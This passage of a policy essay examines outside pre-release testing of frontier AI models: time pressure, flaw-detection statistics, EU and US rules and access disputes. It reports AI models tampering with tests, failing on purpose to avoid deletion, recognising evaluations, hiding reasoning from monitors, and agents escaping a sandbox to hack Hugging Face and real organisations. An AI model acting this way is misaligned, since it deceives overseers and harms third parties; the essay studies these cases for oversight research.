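The Financial Times' sources blamed the rush on rivals such as Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company that holds back a finished model for four weeks loses four weeks of sales and perhaps some customers. It bears those losses alone, but if the extra testing reveals a way to misuse the model, most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed. Competitors benefit as well, since a disaster caused by one company's model would damage trust in the others too. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore stop testing sooner than the public would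 want.

Frequent releases make the problem worse. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a four-week outside test would have taken more than a third of that time. Each new model also makes the previous one less valuable, so developers lose more by waiting.

The long testing of GPT-4 fits this explanation. OpenAI began recruiting experts for it in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT started the competition for users. Another explanation is that GPT-4 was unfamiliar and nobody had tests ready for it, in which case testing would have taken months with or without competition.

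The best evidence against the argument that competition shortens testing is that METR's time on OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, though competition didn't ease during that year. Public criticism may have led OpenAI to allow more time, since the longest testing period came four months after the Financial Times report. Four models are too few to tell whether the criticism caused the change or OpenAI thought GPT-5 deserved more attention.

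Developers have also delayed work over security concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra because hackers might use it to outpace defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It released the model less than four weeks after announcing the delay. OpenAI had also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its models compromised Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July and stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems.

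These pauses show that companies sometimes wait despite competition, but these companies were already under scrutiny for harm their own models had done, so waiting protected them as well as the public. OpenAI spent its training pause strengthening its infrastructure and monitoring, which is different from giving outside testers more time with a finished model. The argument that competition discourages waiting is more convincing where the harm would be spread thinly across many users and hard to trace to one company.

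### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how extra days of testing raise the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose that a flaw appears in 1 of every 2,000 attempts and that a team makes 300 independent attempts a day. After *n* attempts, the chance that the team has seen the flaw at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Days | Attempts | Chance of seeing the flaw | 95% upper bound if the team finds nothing |
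|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 36% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 78% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 6,000 | 95% | 0.05% |

The team has just over a 50% chance of finding the flaw in five days and a 95% chance in twenty.

The last column is for a team that has found nothing and doesn't know how common the flaw is. If the flaw's rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers would have found a flaw more common than that at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

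Five days of testing can miss a flaw that appears once in 500 attempts, and twenty days can miss one that appears once in 2,000. Even the lower rate would mean up to 500 failures in every million similar requests, and a popular model can receive a million requests quickly.

In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI gives an automated attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. A model that resists 99.9% of independent attacks would have about a 37% chance of withstanding 1,000.

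### Why real testing doesn't follow the formula

Real attempts are not independent, because cheating can be concentrated in particular tasks. In about 1% of all o3's attempts, METR caught it cheating by tampering with a test to get a high score. On one task, speeding up a program for a graphics chip, it cheated successfully in 5 of 24 attempts. If every attempt had carried the same independent 1% chance, the probability of five or more cases in 24 would have been about four in a million. A team that left out this task would have found the problem much harder to spot, however many days it spent on the others.

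Testers also repeat themselves. Suppose the 300 daily attempts in the example are 30 ideas, each tried in ten close variations that succeed or fail together. Twenty days then produce 600 independent attempts instead of 6,000, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. A report that gives only the total number of prompts can therefore make a test look ten times as informative as it was.

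Dependence between attempts can also help the testers. A skilled attacker learns from failure, so her thousandth attempt is likely to be better aimed than her first, but the formula treats the two as equal. It probably overstates how much a script achieves in another week and understates how much a person does.

More time also lets testers build better tests, a benefit the formula leaves out. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and find the obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones to the model or rerun tests that failed. The results are then shallow, and evaluators have little confidence in them. After its six days with o1-preview, METR reported that the model didn't exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's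 capabilities.

Apollo Research faced the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Running its existing tests more times would not have been enough.

Sometimes evaluators need the extra time before the model arrives. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a huge margin of error, if those attempts were discarded. METR considered none of these figures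 robust. Another month of testing with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. Evaluators need tasks that are harder to cheat on, which they can build between releases if they have the money and staff.

### The EU's 20 business days

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains the best-known benchmark for testing time. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", where systemic risks are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. In the AEF-1 standard, evaluators described the same period as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

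Twenty business days, or four weeks, gives evaluators time to design a test, find its faults, run it and analyse the results. The word "most" allows exceptions. A set of multiple-choice questions that already works may need only a day or two, while a study of people doing laboratory work with a model's help could take months. But the code lets the company make the first judgement about how long its tests need, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to decide that they need less time.

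The code also has two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators. A company doesn't need them for a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable model that has already been assessed. It also doesn't need them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception is reasonable for small updates, although the company makes the comparison itself. The second could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators remain scarce.

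Few documented access periods come close to the benchmark. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August. But it shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the public record doesn't show whether it kept access until the release. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the benchmark.

Longer testing has drawbacks besides lost sales. The developer's staff have to supervise the testers for longer, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change considerably during 20 business days, so testers may end up examining a version the company no longer plans to release. Evaluators could reduce this problem by spending the first weeks building and debugging their tests on an early checkpoint, then rerunning them on the launch candidate in the last few days. OpenAI already had both kinds of version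 available when it sent o3 to outside assessors.

When testing ends relative to release matters as much as how long it lasts. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before release, and its preliminary results on GPT-5 came six days before release. OpenAI could have fixed a faulty filter in that time, but if a problem had required more training, the company would have had to delay the launch or release the model anyway.

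### Testing outside the release schedule

Some evaluators now do their longest work separately from any launch. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broad risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. Such assessments aren't cut short by a launch date, but they may not cover a particular release at all, so they don't replace testing a model before its release.

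Some evidence about a model's risks becomes available only after its release. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which had come out the month before. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

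## What outside tests find, miss and change

A test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network. One success without cheating shows that it can. A failed attempt has several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. It might succeed against a different kind of network. The released version may be more capable than the one tested, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. More days of testing make rare dangerous behaviour easier to catch, but only among the kinds of attempt the tester thinks to make.

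Developers concede much of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Alarming results need checking too, because a model can reach the right answer by cheating. The UK's AISI built a monitor to spot cheating in its hacking tests, and treats the measured rates as a minimum because the monitor may miss cases. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. If it had succeeded, its score would have been useless as a measure of the skill being tested.

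### Why testers miss dangers

Testers underestimate a model's danger if they do poor "elicitation", the work of drawing out its best performance. METR warned of this after testing o3 with only simple scaffolds, and longer exercises have a similar problem. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, experts used the model to work through two technical scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In each, at least 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without its help. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

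Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for these results and for the company's admission that the teams had significant tool and software problems that weren't necessarily the model's fault. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect problems that a determined attacker could fix. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that does.

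Testers also miss risks they don't look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four co-authors, examined six early exercises on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some testers with broad instructions and little time kept returning to whichever risk produced harmful answers most easily, so risks that were harder to elicit may have gone untested. Automated testing also had gaps, because the programs that judged the answers were trained on datasets containing only certain types of offensive reply.

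Even a sound test result can understate what a later version of the model can do. The first version of Claude Mythos that the UK institute tested never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

The software around a model can also change test results. For instance, a reassuring result from testing Fable 5.2's filters doesn't apply to Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. Customers can also connect a released model to tools that no tester gave it.

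### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The model seldom deceived anyone in Apollo's scenarios, but it often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the good behaviour, and Anthropic included that caveat in the system card. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research. The tests found no confirmed case, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research, which left fewer chances to observe sabotage.

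Published figures on evaluation awareness vary widely, partly because testers count different things. The table below draws on Apollo researcher Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025); *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS; cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026); and *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the UK institute's work.

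| What testers counted | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it remarked on the test unprompted | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1–2% | Hobbhahn |
| Interactions in which it disclosed awareness of the test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | IAPS |
| Tests that it correctly identified as tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | IAPS |
| Audit transcripts in which internal activity linked awareness to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | cheema |
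| Runs in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% | 凤凰网科技 |

Opus 4.6 recognised most tests but rarely disclosed this. Its predecessor recognised slightly fewer (72%) but disclosed it more often, in 11% of interactions. A tester who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that test awareness had fallen.

The 96% figure is part of a larger body of work that the UK's AISI published on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also considered this possibility in 96% of customers' requests, doing so wouldn't help it distinguish tests from ordinary use, and its conduct in tests could still predict its conduct elsewhere. If it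 did so in only 5% of those requests, it would have a fairly reliable sign that it was being tested, which it could use to decide when to behave well.

There is less evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave models a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with real flaws in its scoring. These results fit a model that spots obvious traps, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very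 tentative.

Apollo has stronger evidence. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers added it. Anthropic's 43% figure covers choices that awareness influenced, but cheema objects that the system card gives little information on whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse, because it assumes that nobody real will suffer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked strangers on GitHub. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The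 researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines capability tests less than tests of conduct. A model that writes a working attack in a test has the skill to write one elsewhere, whatever it believed at the time. Low scores are less reliable, because a model can fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did this, but it is a reason why a developer who cites a low score to justify release should explain how it checked for deliberate failure, for example by fine-tuning the model.

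Testers often look for awareness and deliberate failure in the model's chain of thought, which is becoming a less reliable guide. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK institute (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

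Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. This access would also let them steer the model by changing its internal activity during a test, as testers did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Testing before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. But the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an outside test tied to a launch would never have covered it.

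OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. They had the affected system repaired, and the hacking tests resumed.

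Within days the agents had restored their message board and internet access. From 11 July they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that an agent could have changed the company's private source code, but saw no sign that it had altered public models or datasets.

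Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 20 July staff connected it to the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, and that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July and said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

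OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were searching for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Both organisations agree that the agents wrongly believed OpenAI had implemented a check on their methods.

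METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a concern for outside testers, who depend on such transcripts.

OpenAI's findings help explain why a conventional test could miss this behaviour. Agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning did most of the damage, so a test with limited computing power might have ended before they turned to outside systems. The agents also achieved things together that METR believes none could have achieved alone, which a test of a single agent wouldn't reveal. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Testing the finished product would therefore have made the model look far safer than it was in OpenAI's research environment.

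Outside testers had seen part of the problem, since the incident came from the same tendency to cheat that had spoiled METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR was measuring the model's abilities and had no role in securing the environment where OpenAI ran its hacking tests.

OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training, for the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert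 is false. OpenAI chose these measures itself, and METR's investigation didn't cover them.

METR acknowledged that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but an invited investigator's tone is still likely to be milder than its evidence might justify.

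Outside tests can themselves cause harm that goes unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. One incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February and didn't discover the incident until August.

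### What outside findings changed

Fixes to safeguards are the easiest effect to document, because the tester's finding and the repair concern the same flaw. For example, OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent after the US institute's tests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents such repairs as a regular result of the UK institute's work with developers. In each case the developer decides what to fix and whether the fix is good enough for release.

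Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find problems that no outsider has reported. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of unauthorised access and found three. While preparing transcripts for METR to review, it found a fourth in a set that the original search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

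Outside tests are harder to connect to delayed releases. OpenAI decided on its own to postpone GPT-6 Astra, and it paused training after an attack that Hugging Face detected before OpenAI did. A company that moves an unannounced launch date because of a tester's finding may leave no public trace, so there could be more such delays than the public record suggests.

Some outside work has no visible effect on a release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which had declined to give one for lack of time. Apollo hadn't reported a danger, but the questions it was meant to examine were still unanswered.

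Mythos 5.2 is a more contentious case. A few days before its release in November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate. Anthropic's decision isn't necessarily wrong, because a company-wide speed-up is only an indirect measure of what one model can do. But outsiders can't tell whether METR's estimate influenced the decision.

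### The restrictions on Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known case of a restricted release. In April 2026, the company itself decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and chose which partners could use it. Anthropic had already used the model internally for weeks, so it probably knew about this ability from its own tests.

The UK institute's April report on Mythos Preview's hacking progress also made Anthropic's explanation that the model was too dangerous to sell more believable, even if Anthropic would have restricted the model without it. A sceptic might suspect a company of making such a claim to advertise its product, but the institute has no stake in Anthropic's sales.

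By September, Anthropic was restricting only the Mythos version to vetted organisations and was offering Fable to everyone. This changes which outside tests matter most. While Anthropic withheld the model, the main question was what it could do. Testing the filters matters more for a public release, because anyone who gets past all of them has something close to Mythos.

Evidence about such filters is mixed. Trajectory Labs got a complete attack with Fable 5.1's help, but only by also using a weaker model. The UK government reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user, but probably not a well-funded criminal group. Vetting reduces that risk for Mythos, whereas for Fable the risk depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and blocks an attack.

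### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and his co-authors argued in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They objected more to how companies and policymakers talk about red-teaming than to the practice itself, and they accepted that companies may use it effectively in private.

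Their argument starts with the lack of an agreed definition. Some of the six exercises they studied targeted specific national security risks, while others targeted any "harmful" behaviour. Some companies ran one round, while others used early results to plan the next. Executive Order 14110 defined red-teaming but did not specify who should take part, what resources they needed or how they should report their findings. A company could therefore do very little and still truthfully announce that it had red-teamed its model. Although the term is still used vaguely, defenders can reply that some tests are now far more precise. The US and UK institutes' joint tests, for example, specified the tasks, the number of attempts and the comparison models.

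Feffer and his colleagues add that vague goals and short deadlines push testers towards easy targets. This objection is weaker for specialists with a defined task, such as the organisations that spent their time looking for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. It still applies to dangers nobody has thought of, because they have no specialists yet.

They also complain that outsiders can't check the results. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Developers now publish much more, but Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research, which shows that the complaint still applies where the stakes are high.

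The most damaging criticism of red-teaming is that it often isn't tied to a decision. If no result would stop a release, a test can reassure regulators without constraining the company. After reading public comments to NIST, Feffer and his colleagues concluded that talk of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer them a concrete solution. They also cite a survey that shows broad support for external red-teaming, though not that it works. In that survey, 98% of respondents from leading AI companies agreed that developers should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

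The institutes and METR have repeatedly found flaws that developers didn't know about, and outside tests have led to changes in safeguards. This record is the best reply to the charge that such testing is purely theatrical. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly calls red-teaming fundamental to understanding AI systems, while recommending improvements. The repairs are a convincing argument for testing safeguards, because each one makes misuse harder even if other flaws remain.

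That argument gives weaker support for testing as a check on release decisions. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's biology scores keep rising but the company hasn't clearly stated what score would trigger the next threshold. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers decide what level of risk is acceptable before testing begins. If developers published that level in advance, readers could see whether a bad result had changed the decision or the developer had moved the threshold.

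## Whether voluntary access holds

Outside testing before release has mostly depended on the company's permission. Since 2024, outside testers have faced both refusals from companies and government pressure on companies to refuse.

### Companies that held back

Politico reported in April 2024 that three major developers still hadn't given the UK institute early access, and the institute had no way to hurry them. But Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied models later that year. The companies may have been reluctant, or just slow to agree on terms.

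Google's dispute a year later was about disclosure. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental version and didn't publish a model card until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model. The late report doesn't mean that the tests weren't done, but people who used the model in the first weeks couldn't tell whether they had been. If a company can call a public release "experimental", it can delay its report for as long as it likes.

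Other signatories did less. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded specific capability thresholds set in a draft of that framework. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds. Six companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework hadn't done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

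### Scores for the White House commitments

Individual cases may be unrepresentative. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses 16 companies using 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight White House commitments of 2023. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight in September and Apple in 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

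The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies earned only 35% of the available points for red-teaming, the first commitment on the list. Eight of the 16 companies had documented external red-teaming. The table shows the seven original signatories, all of which had promised to draw on "independent domain experts".

| Company | Overall score | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All listed risks covered |
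|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflection AI | 37% | No | No | No |

A "no" means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they had kept each commitment, so Microsoft may well have used outside testers without writing about it. A "yes" is just as limited, because one documented exercise earned the same point as a programme lasting months, and the researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company's other conduct contradicted it.

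The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done without promising anything. The researchers recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it and whether it changed their behaviour. They single out Anthropic's web page, which lists its commitments and the actions it took on each, as a good example, but they do not endorse Anthropic's claims to have met them.

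### What the frameworks promise

The SaferAI researchers scored the companies' policies instead. They rated 12 safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

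These scores look very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. It is more useful to compare companies with what their rivals already promise. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

All 12 frameworks scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify that safeguards against misuse were good enough, and both kept the right to skip it. G42 scored highest on external audits, at 90%, because it promises one every year. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

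A framework can understate what a company does. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and by October 2026 the company had agreed that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto. That arrangement goes well beyond anything the researchers found in the 12 documents, but it covers only one evaluator at one company. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described the scale of outside assessment as voluntary participation by a few developers.

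### Executive Order 14409

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US government was also considering executive action on new models when it extended its testing agreements in May 2026. IT Pro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described leaked accounts of a draft order that might have forced developers to hand over frontier models 90 days before launch.

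President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for access of "up to 30 days" and makes it voluntary. It gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
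2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

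The timing is sensible because the 30 days come before the release to partners, so officials could report a problem well before any public launch. The period is also about as long as the EU's 20 business days. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms.

The scheme also covers only hacking, not biological weapons or deceptive behaviour. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and has no duty to publish any. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the review applies only to closed models, which leaves out any that people can download. Testing before release matters most for these downloadable models, because a developer can't fix them afterwards.

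In July, the Congressional Research Service said the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. The order also provided no new money. A White House official told Stanciuc that the agencies nevertheless finished the framework by the August deadline.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Their assessments would provide an outside check while keeping the benchmarks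 secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

### Pressure behind a voluntary scheme

Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what that section authorises, so it doesn't stop the government from using other powers. The administration used such powers within two weeks.

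In June a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Insurance Journal (2026) commented that although the order had disclaimed any licensing regime, the administration had "moved to do exactly that". The government lifted its export controls on the models on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The White House asked OpenAI, rather than directing it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release the model in stages. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, publicly warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access departs from the strategy of winning the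 AI race through innovation.

By July the dispute had spread to the companies' choice of partners. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval to give organisations early access to their models. Quartz (2026) describes the programme for this, called Gold Eagle, in which a central government body approves partners. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

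A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's product has a strong reason to accept a voluntary test. This pressure probably makes access more reliable for the US government's own testers, but it makes access less reliable for other testers, because officials who can approve a company's partners can also object to its testers.

### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK institute. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

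Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story. Neither company commented. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counts this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. "Refusal" may overstate the company's responsibility, though, because Politico's account suggests it was complying with the government's request.

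One of the administration's two reasons was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This reason has some force, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities quickly is most useful to defenders while few others have it. But a government testing institute is an unlikely attacker, and it can find faults that the developer could fix before release.

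The other reason, which a senior official gave Politico, was that the developers are American companies and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The record doesn't support calling this a long-standing practice, because the UK institute had tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February, and in 2024 the two governments' institutes had worked together on unreleased models.

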